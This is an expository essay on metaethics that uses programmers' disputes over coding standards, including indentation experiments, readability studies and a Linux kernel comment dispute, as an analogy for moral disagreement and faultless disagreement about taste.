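# Moral competence and coding standards: what the comparison shows about moral reasoning

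## What is being compared, and what is the comparison meant to show?

The comparison between moral reasoning and coding standards is an argument by analogy in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Programmers argue at length over how to write code. They give reasons, sometimes change their minds, and trust some colleagues' judgement more than others', although it is often hard to point to any fact that makes one side right. If arguing this way makes sense in programming, it may also make sense in morality, even without moral facts. People who believe in moral facts can use the same comparison to reply that whether code is good is a matter of fact, and whether conduct is good may be too.

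### Three rules for writing code

Programmers write a program as text, called source code, in a language such as Python or C++. Each language has a strict grammar, and text that breaks it will not run. Within that grammar, two programmers can write the same program in very different ways and get the same results. A coding standard is a set of rules on how programmers should write source code, beyond what the language requires for the program to run. Organisations adopt one largely because many people have to work on the same code for years. Schwartz, in *Style Guides and Rules*, reported that Google had more than 30,000 engineers sharing more than two billion lines of code, with about 60,000 changes a day.

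One common rule covers whether programmers indent lines with the tab key or with a row of spaces. Indentation shows which lines belong together, and the two methods may look exactly alike on the screen. *Style Guide for Python Code* (van Rossum and Warsaw, 2001) sets out conventions for the code that comes with Python, and it puts consistency within a project above consistency with the guide. In the guide's 2015 wording, spaces are "the preferred indentation method" and tabs are only for code that already has them.

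Another rule, one of Google's, calls for names "as descriptive as possible, within reason". A programmer could call the number of days left on a subscription "d" or "days_remaining", and the program would run the same either way. Schwartz explains that people read code far more often than they write it, so the company accepts more typing in return for easier reading.

The last example is the rule that a program should check outside input before using it. If a web page asks for a date of birth and a visitor types in computer code instead, a program that does not check the input may run the code and give the visitor control of part of the machine. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University puts this rule first in its *Top 10 Secure Coding Practices* and claims that proper checking can remove "the vast majority of software vulnerabilities". The list gives no count to support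 this claim, but the danger is easy to demonstrate.

### Competence, facts and realism

Moral competence is the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it and reach a judgement for appropriate reasons. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from moral performance, which is producing acceptable verdicts or actions, whatever the reasons. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), which is also about testing AI systems, divides competence into five abilities: identifying a case's morally relevant features, weighing them, explaining why each one matters, combining them into an overall judgement, and recognising when more information is needed.

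Kilov and colleagues use arithmetic to explain the difference between competence and mere prediction. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so its predictions would not make it competent at mathematics. Similarly, a beginner can satisfy most of Google's C++ guide by fixing whatever a software checker flags, without knowing what the rules are for. According to Schwartz, some of the company's C++ specialists estimated in 2018 that software could check about 90% of the guide's rules. Arithmetic, however, has right answers that can differ from the popular ones, which the other cases may lack. If morality has no such answers, it is much less clear what a competent moral judge is better at.

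A fact of the matter makes one answer to a question correct whatever the people arguing think or feel about it. *Moral Anti-Realism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1,000. The stone would still be carbon if everybody believed otherwise, but it would be worth more if everybody came to think so. Even then, a lone seller who thinks the going price is $5,000 is mistaken. Coding standards provide many local facts like this one. Google's C++ guide forbids exceptions, which are widely used elsewhere to handle errors, and an engineer who thinks the guide allows them has misread it. The open question is whether anything makes a guide that forbids exceptions more correct than one that allows them.

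Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. *Morality Is Objective*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that defends realism, gives the example of hitting a baby with a hammer, and argues that this is wrong even if the attacker, an onlooker or a whole society approves. Moral anti-realism is any view that denies realism, and its forms differ greatly. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgements do not aim at truth. For the philosopher A. J. Ayer, calling stealing wrong was roughly saying "stealing!!" in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists think that moral judgements aim at truth but are never true, much as an atheist thinks of statements about God. Non-objectivists accept moral truths but think they depend on us, as a diamond's price does. Rejecting realism therefore does not commit someone to the view that anything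 is permissible. A non-objectivist can believe in moral knowledge, just as a jeweller can know what a stone will sell for.

### The argument, and the same argument in reverse

The argument from coding standards has five steps. It is a reconstruction of a line of thought, not any particular author's doctrine.

1. Programmers debate coding standards with reasons, and some of them are more competent judges than others.
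2. No fact of the matter makes one coding standard correct.
3. So a debate can be meaningful, and people can be more or less competent at it, without a fact of the matter.
4. Moral debate is similar to debate over coding standards in the respects that count.
5. So moral debate would not be empty even if there were no moral facts.

The conclusion is conditional, and a realist could accept it and remain a realist. But the realist would lose one popular argument for realism, which is that because people plainly reason about right and wrong, some better than others, there must be something for them to be right about.

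There is good evidence for the first step. In *PEP8 and 4 spaces*, a 2014 thread on a Python mailing list, one contributor recommended spaces to people who care about tools that expect them, and tabs to people who want readers to choose how the code looks. In *Go for short variable names*, a post on the blog Word Aligned, a programmer objects to long descriptive names because they often obscure the structure of the code. Google also has a formal way to recognise competence. According to its *Knowledge Sharing*, engineers earn a certificate in a programming language by sending their work to a central group of reviewers, who comment on it until they find little left to correct. Every change to the code needs approval from somebody who holds the certificate, and between 1 and 2% of engineers serve as reviewers. The certificate is evidence that programmers treat some colleagues as better judges,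 but it is weaker evidence that those colleagues would judge well outside Google, because it certifies mastery of Google's own practices.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 are the ones to test.

Some people who know the practice support the claim in step 2 that no fact makes one standard correct. Schwartz writes that "good versus bad is subjective, and tailored to needs", and Vee, who studies code from the perspective of rhetoric and writing, holds that what counts as good code should depend on the context in which it operates. But the claim is much easier to accept about tabs and spaces than about unchecked input. This is a problem for the argument, because the rule that fits step 2 best is also the one that seems least worth debating. Google settled its indentation rule largely so that its engineers could stop discussing it. The argument needs a rule that no fact settles but about which reasons still matter,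 and descriptive names are a better candidate than tabs.

The problem with step 3, which moves from programming to debate in general, is that programmers' reasons rely heavily on facts. If a team wants code that newcomers can follow, there is a fact about whether longer names help, and a good judge may just be someone who knows more of these facts. The debate would then draw on facts, even if no single fact made one standard correct. People can also argue seriously about nothing, so the existence of the debate does not prove that it is meaningful.

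The similarity in step 4 is doubtful for a different reason. Members of a software team usually want the same thing, a program that works and that they can keep changing, and anyone who dislikes the team's rules can leave. Moral demands, by contrast, seem to apply to people who share no project and cannot leave.

A realist can keep the first and fourth steps, deny the second, and use the comparison to support realism. Programmers argue with reasons, and some judge better than others, because there are facts about the quality of code which the better judges see more clearly. Moral debate is similar in the relevant respects, so there may also be moral facts which better moral judges see more clearly.

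*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2020), a post on the blog The Programmer's Paradox, supports the premise about code. It acknowledges a little truth in the idea that quality is subjective, but attributes much of the disagreement to programmers' bias toward their own code. The programmers who take over the code after the original one leaves are better judges. Bad code takes them longer than it should to understand, and that time can be measured. The rule on outside input supports the realist even more strongly, since an unprotected program is open to attack whether or not its author thinks so.

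Still, these are facts about effects. To conclude from "this code takes twice as long to read" that "this code is worse", a person has to assume that readers' time matters, and the realist has to explain what makes that assumption true. The entry *Metaethics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this gap with David Hume, who seems to have held that no collection of plain facts implies an "ought" without an evaluative premise. Software teams rarely discuss whether readers' time matters, because everyone already accepts that it does.

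The same entry includes a consideration that favors the realist. A convention seems to give people a reason to comply only if it is just, reasonable or otherwise good, so some standard that is not a convention appears to lie behind it. Programmers do judge their conventions this way. According to Schwartz, the people who write the rules at Google begin by asking what goal a rule would advance. But the goal belongs to the company, and another company could have a different one. As it stands, then, the reversed argument supports only facts about which code serves a given purpose, and a moral realist normally wants more than that.

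### Earlier comparisons of craft and morality

Doubts about whether moral judgement resembles technical skill go back at least to Plato. In the *Protagoras* (319b–d), Socrates says that the Athenians in their Assembly consult builders about buildings and shipwrights about ships. They laugh at and shout down anyone else who tries to advise them on these matters, however rich or well born. But when they deliberate about governing the city, they will listen to a smith, a shoemaker, a merchant or a sea-captain, and nobody objects that the speaker never had a teacher. Socrates infers that the Athenians think this kind of excellence cannot be taught.

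Protagoras, the professional teacher Socrates is talking to, has a different explanation. In his myth, Zeus orders Hermes to distribute justice and respect to everyone, because cities could not exist if only a few people had them, as only a few have medicine. Everyone may therefore advise on justice, since everyone has some share in it, which Protagoras says they acquire through teaching and practice. The exchange bears on how similar the two debates are, because Google's reviewers look like the shipwrights, whereas many people would resent a certified panel on right and wrong. Some philosophers count this reluctance to defer to moral experts as evidence against realism. On Protagoras's account, the reluctance shows only that moral competence is widespread, which leaves open whether there are moral facts for it to track.

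In Plato's *Euthyphro* (7b–d), Socrates says that people who disagree about which of two numbers is greater can settle the matter by doing a sum. If they disagree about size, they can measure, and if about weight, they can use a balance. The disagreements that make people enemies concern right and wrong, the noble and the disgraceful, the good and the bad. Programmers can similarly time two versions of a program to learn which is faster, but no measurement can settle how much speed to give up for clarity. Socrates observes that people lack an agreed method for settling moral questions, but such questions could still have correct answers, and he spends the rest of the conversation looking for the correct account of holiness. The passage is therefore not an early argument for anti-realism.

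Hill (2021) links programming and ethics for a different purpose. *Computing Ethics for the Ethics of Computing* describes a course in which she presents moral theories to computing students as function headings, which list what a named piece of a program takes in and what it returns. Consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, takes in a moral quandary and some knowledge of causes, and returns a score for each action. Deontology, the ethics of duty, takes in the quandary and a set of duties. Virtue ethics requires a model of good character, and intuitionism requires only the quandary. Hill also compares virtue ethics to deep learning, a method of training AI systems, because both can deliver an assessment without a chain of reasoning to justify it. She tells students firmly that no mechanical procedure exists for making ethical decisions, and she has no research showing that the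 technique helps them. Her analogies compare moral theories to programs, whereas the argument from coding standards compares moral debate to debate about programs, so her examples are little evidence for or against that argument.

Brent Yorgey, who teaches programming, observes in *Code Style and Moral Absolutes* (2019) that programmers tend to treat good style as a moral issue, feeling virtuous when they follow good practice and guilty when they do not. Yorgey is describing attitudes, whereas a writer in *Communications of the ACM* argues from the ethics of care that bad code is itself a moral wrong in the case of neglected software. The analogy between the two debates does not depend on bad code being morally wrong.

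Yorgey thinks a teacher has to make students feel guilty about leaving out explanatory comments, because they do not believe they will forget how their own code works, and so arguments about the future fail to persuade them. An anti-realist could suggest that moral guilt is likewise a means of getting people to comply. A realist could answer that the students' guilt serves an interest they really have, whether they see it or not. The drawback, in Yorgey's view, is that people come to treat rules learned this way as absolute and stop examining them. His counterexample is competitive programming, where contestants race to solve set problems and the organisers guarantee the form of every input. Code to handle unexpected input is a waste of time there, so Yorgey leaves it out, although it took him a long while to stop feeling bad about it.

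## What do programmers disagree about when they argue over a coding standard?

Step 2 of the argument from coding standards is the claim that no fact of the matter makes one standard correct. But a standard is a list of rules, and two programmers who argue over a rule may disagree about several things at once. They may need a common practice without caring much which one it is. They may also have different beliefs about the rule's effects, weigh competing goals differently, or just like different things. Facts can settle only some of these disagreements, so step 2 may be true of some rules and false of others.

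### Four kinds of question

A coordination question is one where people need to settle on the same answer, but it hardly matters which. Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues (2019), in *Indentation*, mention the naming of variables, the labelled values in a program. The usual guideline is to start these names with a small letter in Java, as in "originalValue", and with a capital in Pascal, an older language. Neither group of programmers would gain much by switching. No fact favours either spelling until a group has a convention, which newcomers then have good reason to follow because everybody else does.

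A question of effect is about what a rule causes, and observation or experiment can answer it. For example, the case for requiring programs to check outside input depends on whether attackers can get in if a program skips the check.

Questions of priority are about how to weigh competing goals. Google's rule on descriptive names raises one. Even if programmers agreed on exactly how much time long names save newcomers and how much extra time they take experts, they could still disagree about whose time matters more.

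The remaining kind of disagreement is about taste, where each side reports or expresses a liking and neither need be mistaken. (Programmers who praise someone's "good taste" in software usually mean more than this.) Pascal programmers group statements between the words "begin" and "end", and they can either align the statements with those words or indent them further. In *Program Indentation and Comprehensibility*, Miara, Musselman and colleagues (1983) tested both layouts and found the same average score on a quiz about the program, 5.6 out of 10. Equal averages in one experiment do not rule out a small effect, but a programmer who prefers one layout for its looks is not making a claim that a quiz could refute.

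### A dispute about comments in the Linux kernel

Most real disputes mix these questions. *Coding-style exceptionalism* (Brown, 2016) describes one among Linux kernel developers. It began when Dan Carpenter's checking tool flagged a line of cryptographic code that used a single vertical bar for "or" where programmers normally write two. Carpenter knew that the program would give the same result either way, but found it "hard to tell the intent". Others suggested that the programmer had used one bar for speed, and Brown confirmed that it saved one machine instruction.

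Once people were looking at the code, Ingo Molnar, another developer, complained about its surplus brackets, an overlong name and the layout of its comments. Comments are notes for human readers, and the computer ignores them. The kernel's style guide had two rules for multi-line comments. In most of the kernel, the opening marker had to be on its own line, with the text starting on the next. In networking code, the text had to start on the same line as the marker. Herbert Xu, who maintained the cryptographic code, said that the code followed the networking style. Neither Molnar nor Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, was persuaded.

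Programmers who treat the choice between the two layouts as purely a matter of coordination can still disagree about which code to match. One developer, commenting on Brown's article, called the choice "completely irrelevant" and said that only consistency counts. But Xu could appeal to consistency with the networking code, and Molnar to consistency with the rest of the kernel.

Molnar also made two claims that observation could test. The first was that nobody enforced the networking rule consistently. Brown checked this by searching the whole kernel for comments. Text began on the first line in 48% of the longer comments in the main networking directory and 54% of those in the network drivers. It did so in 29% and 25% of those in the two cryptographic directories, about the same as in the kernel as a whole. So Molnar was right, and Xu's account did not fit most of the cryptographic comments.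 Molnar's second claim was that the exception was "super distracting" for people reviewing code. Brown thinks this plausible because people who are good at spotting bugs notice when small things look out of place. If it is true, reviewers should work more slowly or miss more errors when layouts vary, but Brown reports no measurements of either.

Brown's count does not settle whether the developers should enforce or abolish a rule that half the code doesn't follow. Abolishing it would make the kernel more uniform, while keeping it would leave the networking developers free to run their own part of the project as they liked. Choosing between these is a question of priority. So is whether to use the single bar, which saves the machine one instruction but briefly puzzles each new reader. Joe Perches, another developer, suggested adding a comment to explain the intent, which would keep the speed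 and remove most of the puzzlement. An option like this can sometimes end a dispute about priority by making it unnecessary to choose between the ends.

The remaining disagreement is about taste. Brown accepts that many people see an empty line in a comment as purely a matter of taste. They may be right about the empty line, and Molnar may still be right about the drawbacks of having two layouts.

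### Whether to indent

Another developer who commented on Brown's article wished that a cognitive scientist would test such questions and settle them. Researchers have been trying to do this for indentation since 1974. Their work is easier to interpret if we separate three decisions: whether to indent at all, how deeply, and whether to use tabs or spaces. Python programmers have to indent, because indentation is part of the language's grammar. In Java, C++ and Pascal, the computer ignores indentation, so it can only help human readers.

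Miara and colleagues gave 86 students a two-page Pascal program that counted how often each word occurred in a text. Some copies had no indentation and others were indented in steps of two, four or six spaces. All the students had 20 minutes to answer a quiz about the program. The more experienced students averaged 7.5 out of 10 with two-space indentation and 6.3 with none, while the novices averaged 6.0 and 4.5. Among students with the unindented version, half of the novices and 62% of the experienced students spent much of their time marking on the printout which lines belonged together, which indentation would have shown them.

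Bauer and colleagues repeated a modified version of the experiment in 2019, using Java. Their 22 participants, most of them students, worked out what four 17-line programs would print. Each participant saw one program with no indentation and one each with two, four and eight spaces per level. The median times all fell between 85 and 98 seconds, and chance could easily explain the differences in speed and accuracy. Bauer and colleagues concluded that indentation was "simply a matter of task and style".

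That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They recruited 39 people but had to discard the data from 17 because a software error had spoiled the random order of the tasks. They estimated that they would have needed 304 participants to have a good chance of detecting a small effect. The experiment gives reason to doubt that indentation makes a large difference to short programs like theirs, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

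*Indentation in Source Code* (Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which ten students and ten professional developers were asked what each of 12 Java programs would print. The programs consisted almost entirely of conditions inside other conditions, such as "if this number is 7, then, if that number is 12, print T". People needed 48 seconds on average when the code was indented and 134 seconds, or 179% longer, when it was not. Professionals were not significantly faster than students.

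Indentation probably helps because it lets people skip lines that won't run. When a condition is false, nothing that depends on it will run, so a reader of indented code can jump to the next line at the same depth as the condition. Without indentation, the reader has to go through the dependent lines to find where they end. The times fit this explanation. With indentation, people took 60 seconds on programs in which they had to check every condition and 39 seconds on programs with large parts to skip. Without indentation, they took about 145 seconds on either kind.

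Members of the same group tested the explanation in a follow-up experiment with 27 participants, who each read 90 short programs. A computer generated the programs, so the researchers could not have picked examples that favoured indentation. Unindented code took 2.13 times as long to read as indented code, and people gave wrong answers for 17% of the unindented programs, compared with 3% of the indented ones. The ratio of reading times rose from 1.75 to 2.45 as indentation let people skip more code.

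All 27 participants were slower without indentation, but only 13 individually showed the pattern that skipping predicts. Skipping also has trouble explaining the ratio of 1.75, which comes from programs where, according to the researchers' model, indentation gave people nothing extra to skip. The researchers could account for the ratio by changing how the model counted skippable lines, but they made that change after seeing the results. Skipping is therefore well supported as an explanation of why the gap grows, but less certain as an explanation of why it exists.

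### Why earlier experiments missed the effect

Morzeck and colleagues list 12 earlier experiments on indentation, of which only one both found an effect and reported its size. They suggest two main reasons for this. First, many of the experiments used difficult programs, such as sorting algorithms or a solution to the eight queens chess puzzle. People spend most of their time on such a program working out the algorithm, and some are much faster at this than others, so these differences can hide a benefit from indentation. Second, the quizzes included questions that indentation does little to help answer, such as how many lines a program has. Small samples made both problems worse. The first experiment, for example, had only 16 participants.

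*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that the choice of questions matters. Five senior engineers agreed on a ranking of eight pieces of code by how hard they were to understand, and 44 students then took various tests on the same code. The time students needed to work out what the code would do with a given input matched the engineers' ranking best. Results on questions about the form of the code, such as how many loops it contained, hardly matched the ranking. An experimenter who relied on such questions could miss a real difference in how easy the code was to follow.

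This does not explain the result of Bauer and colleagues, who did time people working out a program's output. A more likely reason is that their programs were short and consisted largely of loops. Participants had to work through these line by line while keeping track of changing values, so there was little to skip. Bauer and colleagues thought that indentation might matter more in longer code with more nesting.

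So if readers' time matters, code with many nested conditions should be indented. The figures don't apply to ordinary software, where Morzeck and colleagues expect a much smaller effect, because real programs also contain informative names, difficult algorithms and other things that affect how fast people read.

### How deeply, and with which character

The evidence for a particular depth of indentation is much weaker, because the two recent experiments only compared indented code with unindented code. Miara and colleagues recommended two to four spaces, while Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the depths they tried. Very deep indentation pushes nested code far to the right. In one of the six-space versions of 1983, some statements ran into the 80-column limit and had to continue on the next line. Within a moderate range, the experiments give a team little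 reason to prefer one depth to another, so the team can treat the choice as a matter of coordination.

The 1983 experiment also shows that what people like can differ from what helps them. Overall, the students rated the six-space versions easiest to understand but scored best with two spaces. Miara and colleagues suggest that widely spaced code looks pleasing until someone has to find something in it. The differences in the ratings were statistically weak, and the novices as a group preferred two spaces. But Morzeck and colleagues found something similar with the brackets that mark the start and end of a group of statements. Participants felt that the brackets made the task less demanding, but they were not measurably faster with them. A programmer who correctly reports liking a layout may therefore still be wrong that it helps.

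The choice between tabs and spaces is the most famous of the three decisions, but we can learn the least about it from these experiments because none of them compared the two. Where a tab and a row of spaces look the same on the screen, they can hardly differ in how fast people read them. But tabs let readers set the width of the indentation, while spaces show everyone the same layout. A team that cares about both has to decide which matters more. The larger question is how to get everyone to use the same one, because a file that mixes the two can look orderly on one screen and ragged on another.

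### How far programmers agree on what is readable

Indentation is unusually easy to test because an experimenter can remove it without changing anything else. Most style rules have a vaguer justification, which is that they make code readable. If programmers usually gave the same code similar readability ratings, that would be some evidence that readability is a quality of the code that they detect.

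In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) found considerable agreement among ten Java developers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Each developer rated the same 30 short programs on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation was 0.78. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the programs, rather than from differences between the raters or from chance.

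The statistic has two versions, one for a single developer's ratings and one for the average of all ten, and Sergeyuk and colleagues do not specify which they used. If 0.78 describes the average, the usual conversion formula gives only about 0.26 for a single developer, because ten people who agree rather loosely can still produce a stable average.

The same team had found much less agreement in a larger and more varied group. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024) asked 390 programmers from very different companies whether programs from a set of 120 were readable. Each programmer judged about seven. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.04 among beginners and 0.16 among advanced programmers, so even the most experienced group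 agreed only slightly. The two studies used different statistics, so 0.78 and 0.14 are not directly comparable. A majority also judged most of the programs readable, and measures like Krippendorff's alpha tend to be low when nearly everything receives the same verdict. Still, Sergeyuk and colleagues think that the shared background of the ten JetBrains developers explains part of the difference, and they warn that such agreement may be possible only within a company or a like-minded group.

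Agreement within one company cannot show whether the developers detect the same quality or have learned the same habits. The ten at JetBrains had all worked on a shared body of code, and agreement among Google's certified programmers would be open to the same doubt. A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking developers from companies with opposite conventions to rate the same code, or by checking whether the code that developers call readable is also the code that outsiders understand fastest. Arvan and colleagues did something like the second test and found that the students' ratings were only weakly related to the engineers' ranking. But the five engineers had reached that ranking by agreement, over three rounds of anonymous feedback. The study used it as the standard because no objective definition was available, so it cannot show that the engineers were right.

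Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) re-examined two older collections of readability ratings by 129 people in all. One short fragment of code had received both the highest and lowest possible scores. Vitale and colleagues suspect that some raters valued its brevity, while others objected to its missing indentation and uninformative names. They also calculated that always guessing the most common verdict on a piece of code ("readable", "neutral" or "unreadable") would correctly predict a person's verdict at most 64% of the time in one collection and 47% in the other.

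Vitale and colleagues checked how consistent individual programmers were when rating the readability of code. They took 384 pairs of ratings from each of two collections, each pair from the same person, and looked for anything in the code that could explain the ratings, whether or not they agreed with it. They found nothing in 32% of the pairs from one collection and 23% from the other. These were the researchers' own judgements, and they sometimes disagreed with each other. But if the figures are even roughly right, much of the disagreement between programmers comes from people rating code quickly and inconsistently, rather than from differences in taste or principle.

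Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer, who assembled the larger of the two collections, concluded that people agree significantly on what readable code looks like, "but not to an overwhelming extent" (quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, 2026). Their conclusion is still a fair summary of readability ratings, but agreement can almost disappear when researchers ask instead which of two working programs a person prefers.

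Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, showed 73 experts 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in a pair did the same job but differed in one respect, such as how many comments they had. The experts marked their preference on a six-point scale. Two experts who looked at the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 points when the programs differed in commenting. If they had picked at random, with every point equally likely, the average difference would have been 1.94.

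These preferences can depend on facts about the programs, although Mokhova and colleagues call them subjective because both programs in a pair work. One of the four features they studied, for example, was how fast the time or memory a program needs grows as it handles more data. Some experts disagreed because they assumed circumstances that the task did not mention. A program that is fast with typical data may be very slow with the worst possible data, and which of these matters depends on what the program is for. In a separate survey of 25 software engineers, respondents said that the importance of all four features depended on the requirements of the company or project. Asking programmers which program they prefer without naming a project therefore produces disagreement among people who might agree if they knew what the code was for.

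### What formatters and house styles settle

Many teams end arguments about layout with an automatic formatter, a program that rewrites everyone's code in one fixed layout. The Go programming language comes with a formatter called gofmt, and one developer who commented on Brown's article noted that contributors to Go itself are expected to run it. A formatter settles the coordination question almost completely, and it makes taste irrelevant in practice because the code comes out the same whether or not programmers like the layout.

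A consistent layout is not necessarily a good one. A formatter that deleted all indentation from a Java program would produce perfectly consistent code, but nested conditions would take far longer to read. The developer who called the choice of comment layout "completely irrelevant" may have been right about comments, but layout in general is not irrelevant. Somebody has to choose what the formatter does, and that person faces the questions of effect and priority that everyone else can now ignore. Style guides often give little help. Bauer and colleagues observe that the guides typically recommend an indentation depth without explicit justification, and that the recommendation is only a guess by whoever wrote the guide.

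Formatters also don't affect most of what makes code easy or hard to follow. They can move comments and break long lines, but programmers still have to judge whether a comment is true, whether a name is informative, and whether a large piece of code should be split into smaller ones.

Some coordination questions exist only because of the tools that people happen to share. Another commenter's boss joked that the team's software should strip all formatting from code when programmers stored it, and that each programmer's own formatter should reformat it to their taste when they opened it. A second developer objected that unformatted code is itself a format, which everyone would have to agree on. That is true of the stored code, but if every programmer could see it in their own layout, they would have much less need to agree on how it looked.

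The advice to follow the house style works in a similar way. A programmer who joins a project can usually apply it without knowing whether the project's style is the best one. Except when a programmer should break a rule, the advice settles what to write today, and a newcomer can follow it without asking whether the project should keep its style. The advice also depends on everyone knowing which code the house includes, and in the kernel dispute, Xu and Molnar could both claim to be following it.

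### When a coding dispute has an answer

Once a team has agreed on its goals, the answers to questions of effect bear on what it should do. If the team wants people to follow nested conditions quickly, it should indent them, and a member who disagrees is mistaken. If it wants reviewers to catch as many errors as possible, there is a fact about whether mixed comment layouts hinder them, even if no one has measured it. Coordination questions have an answer once most people have adopted a practice. Before that, several options may be equally good, and the team has to pick one. Questions of taste have no answer beyond what people like, although a team that wants its programmers to be happy can take a vote.

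Questions of priority are harder, because a team can name its goals without saying how much each one matters. A team that wants both fast code and readable code still has to decide how much speed is worth a given amount of a reader's time before it can decide whether to write the single bar. It can settle the rest by measurement. The saved instruction may be worth having in a line that runs billions of times a day but not in one that runs once a week.

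Step 2 is therefore false if it means that no fact ever makes one coding standard better than another. For almost any purpose a software team could have, a standard that told programmers to trust all outside input would be worse than one that told them to check it. But one can still defend the narrower claim that the facts about what rules cause do not by themselves determine which ends to pursue or how to weigh them. Questions of priority are therefore the best examples for the argument, because people who agree on those facts still have reasons to give.

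A programmer can, for instance, argue that a team should give more weight to newcomers' time because its experts will eventually leave. This appeals to a further end, keeping the software in use after they have gone. If everyone accepts that end, the question is again about effects, and the team can look at how often people leave and how long their replacements take to learn the code. If someone asks why the software should stay in use after the people who wrote it leave, the team will need another reason, which measurements of reading speed can't provide.

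## What separates a dispute about taste from a dispute about quality?

A dispute about quality concerns how well a thing meets the standards or ends by which people judge things of its kind. In a dispute about taste, such as one over ice cream flavors, nobody need be mistaken and reasons matter little. When measurement cannot settle how much speed a team should give up for readability, somebody is likely to call the question a matter of taste rather than quality. If that were right, the argument from coding standards would lose its best examples, because disputes about taste are poor evidence that people can reason well without a fact to settle the answer.

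### Disagreement without a mistake

Suppose Anna says chocolate ice cream is delicious and Ben says it isn't. Both have tasted it, and neither has a cold. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He thinks people learn where to expect such disagreements as they learn to talk. Only one answer about the number of chairs in a room can be right, but a teacher who dislikes chocolate ice cream will let a learner call it delicious.

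Some disagreements about taste involve a mistake. In one of Kölbel's examples, two people disagree about which of two film stars was prettier. If one person has forgotten what one of the stars looked like, a photograph may correct the error. Kölbel claims only that some disagreements of this kind are faultless.

A short argument seems to show that none are.

1. Anna believes that the ice cream is delicious, and Ben believes that it is not.
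2. If it is delicious, Ben believes something untrue.
3. If it is not delicious, Anna believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. So either Anna or Ben has made a mistake.

The argument doesn't depend on ice cream, so it would rule out faultless disagreement on every subject. A realist about taste accepts the argument and says that Anna or Ben is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this leaves an obvious difference unexplained. People who disagree about how many others are in a room assume that someone has miscounted, and they count again if it matters, but people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't look for an error.

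A milder realist says that both people may have handled the evidence perfectly even though one of them ended up with a false belief. Kölbel finds it hard to see how someone who knew everything relevant and reasoned flawlessly could still be wrong about sardines. Schafer (2011), however, argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that faultless disagreement about taste is compatible with a realist account of what the words mean. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that moral realists can also allow for faultless disagreement, as long as they understand it in terms of knowledge and justification. So a moral disagreement in which neither person seems to have reasoned badly does not by itself refute moral realism.

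### What "tasty" means

Another way to escape the argument is to deny that Anna and Ben contradict each other. The philosopher John MacFarlane starts from a rule people seem to follow in using the word "tasty". People who have tasted a food call it tasty if they like the flavour and not tasty if they don't. It would be bizarre for someone who had always hated durian, a strong-smelling fruit, to wonder whether it might be tasty. If "tasty" named an objective property, this rule would be unreliable because people like such different foods, and each of us would have to believe that our own sense of taste happened to be accurate.

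Contextualists explain the rule by comparing "tasty" with words like "local". A bar can be local to Berkeley but not to San Diego, and when a speaker just says "local", listeners infer the place from context. Similarly, Anna means that the ice cream is tasty to her, and Ben means that it is not tasty to him. Both are right, because they are talking about different things.

The main problem with contextualism is that it fails to account for disagreement about taste. If Anna says licorice is tasty, Ben can reply, "No, it's not." If she says licorice tastes good to her, he cannot sensibly reply, "No, it doesn't taste good to me." Contextualists also have trouble explaining why people take back what they once said about food. As a child, MacFarlane told his mother that fish sticks were tasty. He now thinks he was wrong, and would not defend the remark by saying he had only meant that he liked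 them at the time.

A contextualist could say that such words refer to the tastes of a group. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, tests this idea on two people riding a roller coaster. Mary says it isn't fun, and John says it is. If "fun" means fun for both of them, John's reply makes no sense, because Mary knows she isn't enjoying herself. If it means fun for most people in some group, John should be able to convince her with a survey, but they aren't arguing about what most people enjoy.

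Lasersohn's solution is relativism, the view that truth is relative to a person. John and Mary make contradictory claims about the same ride, but "the ride is fun" can be true for John and false for Mary. MacFarlane defends a version in which truth depends on the tastes of whoever assesses the claim. This explains the fish sticks case, because the adult judges the child's remark by adult tastes and finds it false. Kölbel, also a relativist, revises step 4 of the argument so that a mistake means believing something untrue from one's own perspective. Anna and Ben can then contradict each other without either being at fault.

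Why relativists should expect anyone to argue is less clear. Kölbel discusses this worry, raised by the philosopher Huw Price. Arguments help people share what they know and find each other's errors, but people have little motive to start one unless they think somebody must be wrong. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* makes the related objection that learning of a faultless disagreement never makes it irrational for either side to keep its belief, whereas learning of other kinds sometimes does.

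Kölbel argues that we need to recognize both subjects that allow faultless disagreement and subjects that don't. Faultless disagreement seems possible about ice cream, since Anna, who likes it, has no reason to reconsider when she hears that Ben doesn't. It is much less plausible for code, because an experienced reviewer's objection gives the programmer a reason to look again. MacFarlane notices the same contrast between "tasty" and "red". People who see green where everyone else sees red begin to suspect the lighting or their own eyes, but people who enjoy a food that others dislike have no similar doubts. Such doubts show that people think they could be wrong, although that belief may itself be mistaken.

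### Good of a kind

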